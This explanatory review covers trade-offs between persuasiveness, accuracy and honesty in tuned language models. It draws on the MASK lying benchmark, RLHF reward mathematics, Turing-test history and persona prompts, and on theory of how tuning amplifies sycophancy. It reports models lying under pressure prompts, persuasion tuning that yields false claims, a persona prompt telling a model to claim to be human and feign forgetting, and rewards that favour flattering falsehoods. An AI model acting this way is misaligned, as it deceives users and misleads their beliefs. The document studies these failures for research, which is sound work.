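# Trade-offs between persuasiveness, factual accuracy and honesty in tuned language models

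## Accuracy, honesty, persuasiveness and the ways models are tuned

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After this first training it can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Tuning, or post-training, is any further training that shapes how the model answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference tuning makes with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before tuning, gave George W. Bush's name and then ran on into senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning the same model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

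Developers tune language models to give answers that people prefer, that sound friendly or natural and, in some research and commercial settings, that change what people think or do. These aims are distinct from accuracy, and the evidence on how tuning for them affects accuracy is mixed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that after OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on human preferences, people liked its answers better and it made things up less often. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive on political issues also made their claims less accurate.

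### Terms

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's checkable statements that are true. Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what its other answers indicate it takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that a receiver accept the statement as true. A model that repeats a false belief is therefore inaccurate but has not lied. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so the paper uses a working definition, in which a belief is the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

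Persuasiveness is how far a message or conversation moves a person's stated belief or behaviour towards a chosen position, whether that position is true or false. Persuasion can make beliefs more accurate. In one experiment reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth.

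The remaining properties concern manner. Human-likeness is how closely a model's output resembles what a person would write. Warmth is wording that readers take as friendly and well-meant, such as empathy, reassurance and informal address. Lambert gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. In one, the model tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. In the other, it acknowledges the stress before recommending a practice run and rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a reply can be made warmer with little change in content. Sycophancy is sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to agree with or flatter the user. A warm reply need not be sycophantic, though a model that learns to reassure users may also learn to agree with them.

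An invented example shows how a model can be accurate, honest or persuasive without being all three. A shop sells a home battery that keeps 70% of its capacity after ten years, and a customer asks the shop's chatbot how much will be left by then.

- Chatbot A learned from an out-of-date data sheet. It answers 90% to the customer and 90% to anyone else who asks. It is wrong and honest.
- Chatbot B answers 70% to a neutral question. With instructions to close the sale, it tells the customer 90%. It has the right figure and is dishonest.
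- Chatbot C replies that the battery keeps 98% of its capacity through the second year and carries a ten-year warranty. Both statements are true, and the customer leaves with the wrong idea.

A fact-checker who saw only the replies would fail chatbots A and B but pass C. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides the ways of misleading into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", its term for technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Chatbot C relies on omission and pragmatic distortion.

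### How researchers measure each property

The oldest way to measure accuracy is to ask a model questions with known answers. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead models to repeat common misconceptions. They also gave models tasks such as summarising a supplied text, and counted fabrications, meaning any claims that the text did not contain, even true ones. They wanted models to be honest as well, but judged that they could not measure honesty because they had no way to infer a model's "belief" and compare it with the output.

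Free conversation has no preset list of correct answers, so researchers must first identify the claims to check. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 political conversations and assessed their accuracy using language models and professional fact-checkers. The same procedure measures information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o's counts and the human checkers' counts had a correlation of 0.87.

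MASK attempts the measurement that Ouyang and colleagues had set aside. Each of its 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model receives a pressure prompt, which is a human-written situation, such as a press release or a grant proposal, where a false statement would serve some other goal. Separately, it receives the question three times without the pressure prompt, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A second language model records which answer, if any, each reply gives, and a program compares the results. If the neutral answers are consistent and the statement under pressure contradicts them, the example counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answer with the known truth, so it measures the model's beliefs rather than what it tells the user under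 pressure.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure: well-known facts, facts the prompt supplies privately, a falsehood the model has already told, invented statistics, half-written drafts that contain falsehoods, and direct requests for disinformation. There is no neutral question for privately supplied facts, because the prompt already contains the answer.

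Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A test that combined the two scores would have counted larger models' greater accuracy as honesty.

The scoring does not count evasive replies as lies, nor contradictions where the model shows no settled belief. The lowest lie rate in the original table was 26.6%, yet no model was honest in more than 46% of cases. Evasion accounts for much of the gap. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of its role, whether it had told the truth, its admissions matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

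*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises two objections that are relevant to MASK. The first is that a model instructed to act for a dishonest company may be playing a role without trying to make anyone believe something false. The second is that a prompt can change what the model believes, in which case its later statement is sincere. The role-play objection is a serious problem for detecting strategic deception, and the admissions do little to answer it, since an actor would also admit afterwards that the lines were false. It matters less for honesty as defined above, which compares assertions regardless of motive. The objection about changing beliefs applies to both. Ren and colleagues tried to address it by excluding prompts that present "new evidence", but the remaining prompts may still change the model's beliefs.

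Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a related check in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They took unsupported claims that a model had made while arguing a criminal case and asked the model whether each was true or false, once outside the argument and once in the middle of it. They classify the original claim as deception if the model rejects it when asked, as with chatbot B, and as hallucination if the model accepts it, as with chatbot A.

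MASK covers only outright falsehoods, so chatbot C would pass it. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a test for that case. A model receives six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and summarises them twice, once with neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution that wants, say, more enrolments. Both prompts give the same facts in the same order. The test then compares which facts each summary includes, how much text each side gets, what comes first, whether the summary keeps the numbers, and how the wording colours them ("just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes it sound small). The inclusion score is the share of favourable facts mentioned minus the share of adverse ones. A summary that includes all six facts scores 0, and one that drops a single adverse fact scores 1/3. The test measures distortion as the change from the neutral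 summary to the institutional one, which allows for a model's ordinary habits. The institutional goal seldom changed which facts appeared and mostly changed their order and wording.

To measure persuasiveness, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model. The effect is the difference in average final opinion, in percentage points, between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The control group matters because some people already hold the target view. Noels and colleagues describe a propaganda experiment in which 47% of readers of a human-written article agreed with its thesis, but so did about 24% of people who had read nothing. They also warn that a reader's rating of how convincing a message seems does not prove that anyone's opinion changed. Wei and colleagues use a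 cheaper substitute for human participants, a second model that plays a juror and reports a probability of conviction after each turn. The score is the final probability minus the starting one, and it does not show whether human jurors would change their minds in the same way.

To measure human-likeness, researchers ask a judge to read a text or hold a conversation and decide whether it came from a person or a machine. A judge who compares one of each and picks the machine as the human half the time is doing no better than guessing. Researchers usually measure warmth with readers' ratings, or with a model that imitates those ratings. To test for sycophancy, they can ask a model the same question with and without a hint of what the user thinks, and count how often the hint makes it abandon a correct answer.

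### How developers tune a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers word by word, just as it first trained on ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. SFT trains the model to match the example answers whether or not they are true, so the model also learns to imitate any confident errors they contain.

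Preference training begins with comparisons. A labeller sees two or more answers to one prompt and marks which is better, and a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the standard form, which Lambert derives, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

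P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and if the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Truth can influence the scores only as far as labellers notice errors and mind them. Ouyang and colleagues told their roughly 40 contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Today another language model often compares the answers, and these models have biases, including a known bias towards long answers.

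Once the developer has a reward model, they can run reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads the answers at this stage. To keep the language model from drifting into odd text that scores well, developers subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the answers become much more probable than they were before this stage. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training can exploit any errors in the reward model's scores, a problem whose mathematics is covered by the theory of reward optimisation.

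In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from a checker instead of from preferences, so the model is rewarded directly for correct results. Wei and colleagues rewarded their model for the change in the simulated juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This outcome-only reward is the same whether the model wins a verdict with real or invented evidence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but skips the separate reward model. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the starting model, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both answers may become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Because the data are the same, truth still affects training only through the judgement of whoever chose the preferred answer.

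In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several candidate replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model that writes the replies is unchanged. If the developer then fine-tunes it on the chosen replies, the method becomes rejection sampling. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at every turn. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. Neither the reward model's scoring nor the selection of dialogues included a check on whether the claims were true.

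### The property or the reward

Tuning a model towards one of these properties may lower another, either because of the property itself or because of how training rewards it. The property itself may be the cause if, for example, reassuring someone leaves little room for bad news, or a persuader who runs out of good evidence has only bad evidence left. Making more claims is not enough to lower accuracy, because accuracy is the share of claims that are correct. A model that goes from making ten claims to making 25 becomes less accurate only if the added claims are less accurate than the original ten.

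A labeller who cannot check a claim rewards confidence, and an outcome-only reward favours whatever works. If such rewards cause the inaccuracy, accuracy should recover when a developer trains for the same warmth or persuasiveness with a reward that also penalises falsehood. If warmth or persuasiveness is itself the cause, accuracy should stay low under the new reward for as long as the model remains equally warm or persuasive. An experiment that only shows accuracy falling as persuasiveness rises cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

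## Passing for human as a test of machines, from 1950 to today

Human-likeness is the oldest of these goals. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it as a test of machines in 1950, and researchers still run versions of his test on language models. As with an outcome-only reward, the score depends only on the judge's final belief, here whether the machine is a person. Because it isn't, a machine can score well only by misleading the judge.

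### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He began with a game in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

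In one of Turing's specimen questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the article he discussed some people's objection that an interrogator could expose any machine by setting it arithmetic, because it would be too accurate. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

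A machine that has the right total but gives a wrong one to pass for human is both inaccurate and dishonest, because it gives the wrong answer to create a false belief. Turing's imitation game rewards this wherever the right answer would reveal that it is a machine. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a person would naturally give, which would include some wrong sums.

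Turing also saw that the test might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that should be called thinking without resembling a person. Turing called this objection very strong but set it aside, reasoning that it would not matter if a machine played well anyway. Success in the test would therefore be evidence of ability, even though failure would prove little.

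Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast about computers around the year 2000, not the criterion of the test. Organisers of later contests nevertheless treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass mark.

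### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, described in 1966 by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, was the first program that people widely mistook for something more than a program, and it made almost no factual claims. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, swaps the pronouns and fits what remains into a stock phrase. If the user mentions a mother, it may respond with a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can ask about the most ordinary things without seeming ignorant. Some users confided in the program, and the tendency to read understanding into simple software is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum objected when others treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test.

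The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY in the early 1970s to be tested on whether it could pass for human. It simulated a patient with paranoia, and psychiatrists who tried to tell its transcripts from those of real patients did about as well as guessing. A paranoid patient may dodge a question or turn hostile, so the role explained many replies that would otherwise have looked like faults in the program.

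In 1990 the American businessman Hugh Loebner set up an annual prize for the program that judges found most human. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, each participant kept to one topic. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. "Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test" (1994), by the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, is the best-known criticism of the contest. Shieber mainly objected that the organisers had removed what made Turing's test hard, the interrogator's freedom to ask about anything. The judges had to stay on the topic and avoid trick questions. A program whose topic is whimsy can also answer with a non sequitur without seeming less human. Shieber also thought the prize premature, and compared it to a flying contest in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which people would have entered with springs on their feet.

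One of the human participants in Boston answered questions about Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than a person could.

The prize ran for almost three decades and drew complaints throughout. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), critics said it put deception ahead of intelligence, encouraged ELIZA-style gimmicks and relied on untrained judges who had to decide quickly.

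Before language models, the most famous claim of a pass came in 2014 at an event at the Royal Society in London, where the organisers announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges. This was just over the pass mark they had taken from Turing's forecast. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) attributes the result to several devices. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, changed the subject often, answered questions with questions, joked and inserted typing errors at random. The designers' choice of persona did the most to excuse the program's failures. Judges expect a 13-year-old to be ignorant of many things and someone writing in a foreign language to use odd grammar, so wrong or clumsy answers made the persona more believable. Goostman made these mistakes because it was a weak program, not on purpose as Turing's machine would have.

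### Human-likeness as a score for neural chatbots

Around 2020, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text began to hold open-ended conversations. Their developers needed a way to measure progress, and several chose human-likeness. "Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot", published by Adiwardana and colleagues at Google in January 2020, introduced a chatbot called Meena. Crowd workers judged whether each of its replies made sense in context and whether it was specific to what the other speaker had said. The mean of the two percentages, for sensible replies and for specific ones, is called the sensibleness and specificity average. Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best rival chatbot scored 56%.

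The second question was meant to stop programs from succeeding with vague replies, as ELIZA had. "I don't know" is a sensible reply to almost anything but is rarely specific to what was said. In the paper's example, someone says they love tennis. "That's nice" would not count as specific, but a reply from a fellow fan who cannot get enough of Roger Federer would. A chatbot that gave the second reply would be making it up, because it has never watched a match. The instructions told workers to mark a reply as not sensible if it seemed factually wrong, so truth had some effect on the score. But workers had to notice the error, and a claim about the speaker's own tastes would hardly look like one. Admitting ignorance also scored lower than a plausible invention. Adiwardana and colleagues left factual accuracy for later work.

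A few months later, Roller and colleagues at Facebook compared their own chatbot, BlenderBot, with Meena in "Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot". They showed judges two conversations side by side, one from each system, and asked which speaker sounded more human and which one they would rather talk to at length. BlenderBot won the first comparison 67% of the time and the second 75%. The researchers had fine-tuned it on conversations chosen to display personality, empathy and knowledge. They reported that it contradicted itself, repeated itself and made up facts, but judges still usually found it more human than Meena.

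OpenAI applied a similar test to news articles. In the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave the model headlines and subtitles from real news stories and had it write articles of about 200 words. Readers then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 52% of the time for the largest model, against 86% for a deliberately bad one. The model had only the headline and subtitle to work from, so it had to invent the rest. Brown and colleagues observed that factual errors could therefore give an article away, but readers mostly missed them.

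In "All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold" (2021), Clark and colleagues asked untrained readers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. The readers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at best. Readers explained their choices more by form, such as grammar and spelling, than by content, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same features. A good humanness score from such judges shows that a text has the surface features they expect from a person, but it is very weak evidence that the text is true.

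### Groundedness and honesty as separate aims

Google's next large chatbot project, LaMDA, kept Meena's two questions and added others. Thoppilan and colleagues, who presented it in January 2022, also scored groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, this is the share whose claims an authoritative source supports. Making the model larger improved sensibleness more than groundedness. Groundedness rose substantially, to about 73%, after the developers fine-tuned the model on examples in which crowd workers had used a search tool to check and correct its claims.

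At about the same time, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless". To be honest, it had to give accurate information, express the right amount of uncertainty, and be truthful about itself and its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same three aims. In 2022 DeepMind went further with its chatbot Sparrow and gave its raters an explicit rule, which the Federer answer would break, that the system must not pretend to have a human identity or life history.

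These aims changed how an assistant behaves in Turing's game without special instructions. Jones and Bergen (2026) note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that a language model without any prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. Human-likeness remained an aim in some work, and later experiments tuned models specifically towards a warmer or more human style.

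### The three-party tests of Jones and Bergen

Most earlier tests of language models used a simpler game, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. In the largest, as Wellyanto and colleagues recount, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. A judge in this game can compare the machine only with a mental picture of how people write. Turing's three-party version should be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. Judges in earlier three-party tests picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

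Jones and Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, first released their results in 2025 and published them with a longer replication in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human and gave a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages.

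The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and a version of ELIZA. All the language models received the rules, some recent news and the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human. In the persona condition, GPT-4.5 and Llama were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine, rather than the person, as the human.

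| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
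| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across the two groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it performed best among five prompts in a preliminary study, so the results do not show how much a typical persona would help.

ELIZA served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention, because if they had guessed at random, every machine would have reached 50% and appeared to pass. They rejected ELIZA most of the time. One interrogator who took it for the human wrote that an AI would not be so rude, so ELIZA passed in that case because it was unlike a modern assistant.

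In the 15-minute version, 205 online workers played 396 games, with about 22 messages in each conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5's win rate of 59% was only just above chance after statistical correction. Interrogators still could not reliably identify the human with the extra time. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% among online workers cannot be attributed to time alone, because the model had also changed.

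Interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of the five-minute games, made small talk in 61%, and probed opinions, feelings or humour in about half. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned language, such as a typing error (27%), followed by the flow of the exchange (23%). Factual accuracy could hardly influence these verdicts. Ignorance was often a better sign of a person than knowledge, since verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Interrogators who made odd remarks or tried to override the model's instructions also tended to reach accurate verdicts, but few did so, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

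### A Finnish test and a spoken one

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in a smaller language. Finnish text makes up little of the training data, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026 they ran 36 three-party games with ChatGPT 5.2, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

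The model passed by the criterion set in advance, but with 36 judges the result is imprecise. Segersven and Henttonen scored each judge +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an undecided one, and the average was 0.03. The spread of the scores implies a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about two times in three, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate ability to find the human. The model also had an advantage because it received the length of the human's reply and matched it.

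The judges' explanations are more informative than the overall score. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of those judgements were correct and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial writer was usually the model. Half of the judges tried this cue first, and it misled them more than any other. Judges who asked about personal experience or probed the known limits of language models did somewhat better.

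People still identify machines more often in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. Developers training a voice system to seem more human could not yet rely on such models in place of human judges.

### What the persona changed

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model convincing. They used that prompt, adding only a length limit. The model was to pose as a Finn between 18 and 35 and, if asked, say it was human. It could forget details, answer evasively, change its view slightly and express uncertainty. To conceal that it was a machine, it was to avoid lists, balanced analysis, "continual friendly validation" and understanding things too quickly.

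Developers reward much of that second group in an assistant. Preference training favours clear structure and full answers, and often reassurance. To seem like a person in a chat, the model had to show less of this, including less warmth. Human-likeness and warmth can therefore conflict, even though people tend to describe both as making a model "more human".

The instructions also affect accuracy and honesty differently. A short, evasive reply contains few checkable claims, so it may contain few errors. A model that pretends to have forgotten something it could easily state is being dishonest, but it adds no false claim about the world. Small talk consists largely of questions about things like home, work and childhood, and the model's answers to these are fabrications. Jones and Bergen scored the interrogators' verdicts, so their win rates don't measure how many false statements the persona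 produced or whether the model became less accurate on ordinary factual questions.

### Deception or social skill

Some critics conclude that the test mainly rewards lying. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) records the objection that the machine must construct a false identity and that doing so is not part of intelligence. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* similarly argues that studies of language models with heavily engineered prompts assess deception strategies rather than the ability to converse. Jones partly agrees, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that "the Turing test is a game about lying for the models" and that the models seem to be very good at it.

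The judges, however, know that one of the two witnesses is a machine and have agreed to let it try to fool them. The role-play objection that Smith and colleagues raised about honesty tests therefore applies here too. Success shows that a model can pose as a person when told to, but it is little evidence of whether the model would do so unprompted. Someone who receives the same messages from a stranger online has not agreed to be fooled, so the claim to be human is an ordinary lie, whether one blames the model or whoever wrote its prompt.

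Jones and Bergen prefer to call the test a measure of human-likeness, or more exactly of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. That would explain why interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose real people, who have no reason to match that idea. In a related account, Segersven and Henttonen say the test measures whether a machine can credibly present itself as a member of a particular community. They cite a test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

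The persona experiment gives some support to this second view. Both versions of the prompt gave the model the goal of convincing the interrogator that it was human, so both required the same deception. Only the character and its manner changed, and GPT-4.5's win rate doubled. Every machine that plays the game has to lie about its identity, and how well it does depends on its social performance.

A fairer design would make both witnesses lie. Jones and Bergen note that parts of Turing's article suggest such a version, with a man and a machine both posing as a woman. Wellyanto and colleagues tried a similar design. A language model with access to ten years of one author's private messages posed as that author, and so did one of the author's friends, while another acquaintance tried to pick the real author. The acquaintances chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds, but ten rounds are too few to distinguish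 this result from chance. When the model competed against the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is also consistent with chance.

Turing never proposed the game as a measure of truthfulness, so it is unreasonable to fault it for not being one. But when a developer uses human-likeness as a target, a model scores better by inventing a personal life, and in some cases by hiding what it knows, unless a separate score such as groundedness penalizes this.

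### Rules on disclosure

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must now tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system and not a person, as Tridwip (2026) reports in *EU introduces world's first AI law*. The Act makes an exception where this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that penalties for high-risk systems are on hold, although Article 50 applies.

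California has two narrower rules. Since 2019, the state has banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to deceive someone into a purchase or to influence a vote. A second law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs with human-like conversation. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

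California added to its protections for children in September 2026. SB 1119 requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The bills signed that month also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Other states may follow with different requirements, since legislators across the country introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

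The disclosure duties in European law and SB 243 both depend on whether people could mistake a chatbot for a person, so a company that makes its chatbot more human-like is more likely to have to disclose that it is a machine. The disclosure corrects only that belief. A companion chatbot can display the notice and still make false claims about itself, such as telling a lonely user that it had a childhood.

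## Theory: when rewarding approval or belief change favours false statements

Preference training and persuasion training, like Turing's game, reward answers for their effect on a person. Whether this favours false statements depends on a few quantities, most importantly how often people notice errors.

### The tuning objective and its solution

When developers tune a model against a reward model, they usually try to make this quantity as large as possible:

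expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far tuning has moved the model. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty prevents drift into odd text and also keeps the model from giving the same few high-scoring answers.

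This problem has an exact solution:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

In the ideal case, tuning reweights answers that the starting model could already give. It changes the odds between any two answers by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β). Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same solution, but real training only approximates it.

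### A worked example

In the earlier example, the home battery keeps 70% of its capacity after ten years. The model can state that figure plainly, or it can produce a polished, reassuring paragraph that falsely gives the figure as 90%. Raters give the polished answer a style bonus b. They catch the error with probability q and then deduct c. On average the false answer scores b − qc more than the true one, so tuning multiplies its odds relative to the true answer by exp((b − qc)/β).

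Let b = 0.3 and c = 1, and let the starting model give the false answer 10% of the time.

| β | Raters catch 20% of errors | Raters catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | odds × 2.7, false answers rise to 23% | odds × 0.37, false answers fall to 4% |
| 0.05 | odds × 7.4, false answers rise to 45% | odds × 0.14, false answers fall to 1.5% |

The break-even point is q = b/c, here 30%. If raters are less likely than this to catch an error, training makes the model produce more errors, even when raters penalise every error they see. A smaller β makes the change larger but never reverses its direction. Anything that helps raters catch errors, such as a second model that argues the other side, can raise q above the break-even point for a given question.

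Best-of-N sampling responds even more sharply because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. If a reward model has learned these average scores and raters catch 20% of errors, the false answer wins whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 72% of the time with 12 candidates. If raters catch 40%, the user sees the false answer only when all 12 candidates are false.

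Most importantly, the example leaves out a polished true answer, which would earn the bonus with no risk of a penalty and so beat both of the others. Suppose the starting model gives such an answer 5% of the time, the false one 10% and the plain one 85%. With q = 0.2 and β = 0.1, false answers then rise only to 13%. With β = 0.05, they fall to 3% because most answers are then polished and true. A preference for polish therefore causes a lasting trade-off only where the truth cannot be made as appealing as the falsehood, as with bad news, or where the starting model hardly ever produces the appealing true version.

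The example also treats q as fixed, but raters catch more errors in some subjects than in others, so one round of tuning can improve accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones. Polish may also hide errors, in which case tuning lowers q. Raters also penalise true answers by mistake. If they do this to the plain answer with probability f, the break-even point rises to b/c + f. The reward is the same for an honest mistake as for a lie, so the example concerns accuracy and does not address honesty.

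### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same solution to cases where a user states a false belief and the model either agrees with it or corrects it. They prove that tuning makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. If tuning is light, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough.

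Average scores can mislead under heavy tuning. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the remaining 1% score +1. Agreement scores lower on average, and light tuning (β = 1) makes it slightly rarer. Under heavier tuning (β = 0.1), the few high-scoring answers outweigh the rest, and the odds of agreement rise about 220-fold. A developer who tested only light tuning would see sycophancy fall and wrongly expect it to fall under stronger tuning too.

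Amplification does not occur when the reward reliably favours corrections, including among the highest-scoring answers. It also does not occur when the starting model already corrects the user almost every time, because the shift is proportional to the share of agreeing answers multiplied by the share of correcting ones.

Tuning can amplify a preference for agreement but does not create it, so Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favour agreement. If the reward model can represent raters' preferences, whether light tuning favours agreement depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing answer. A few errors that raters find glaring can therefore outweigh a majority of mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine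 such pairs and the correction 99% of the time in a tenth pair, the average slightly favours correction.

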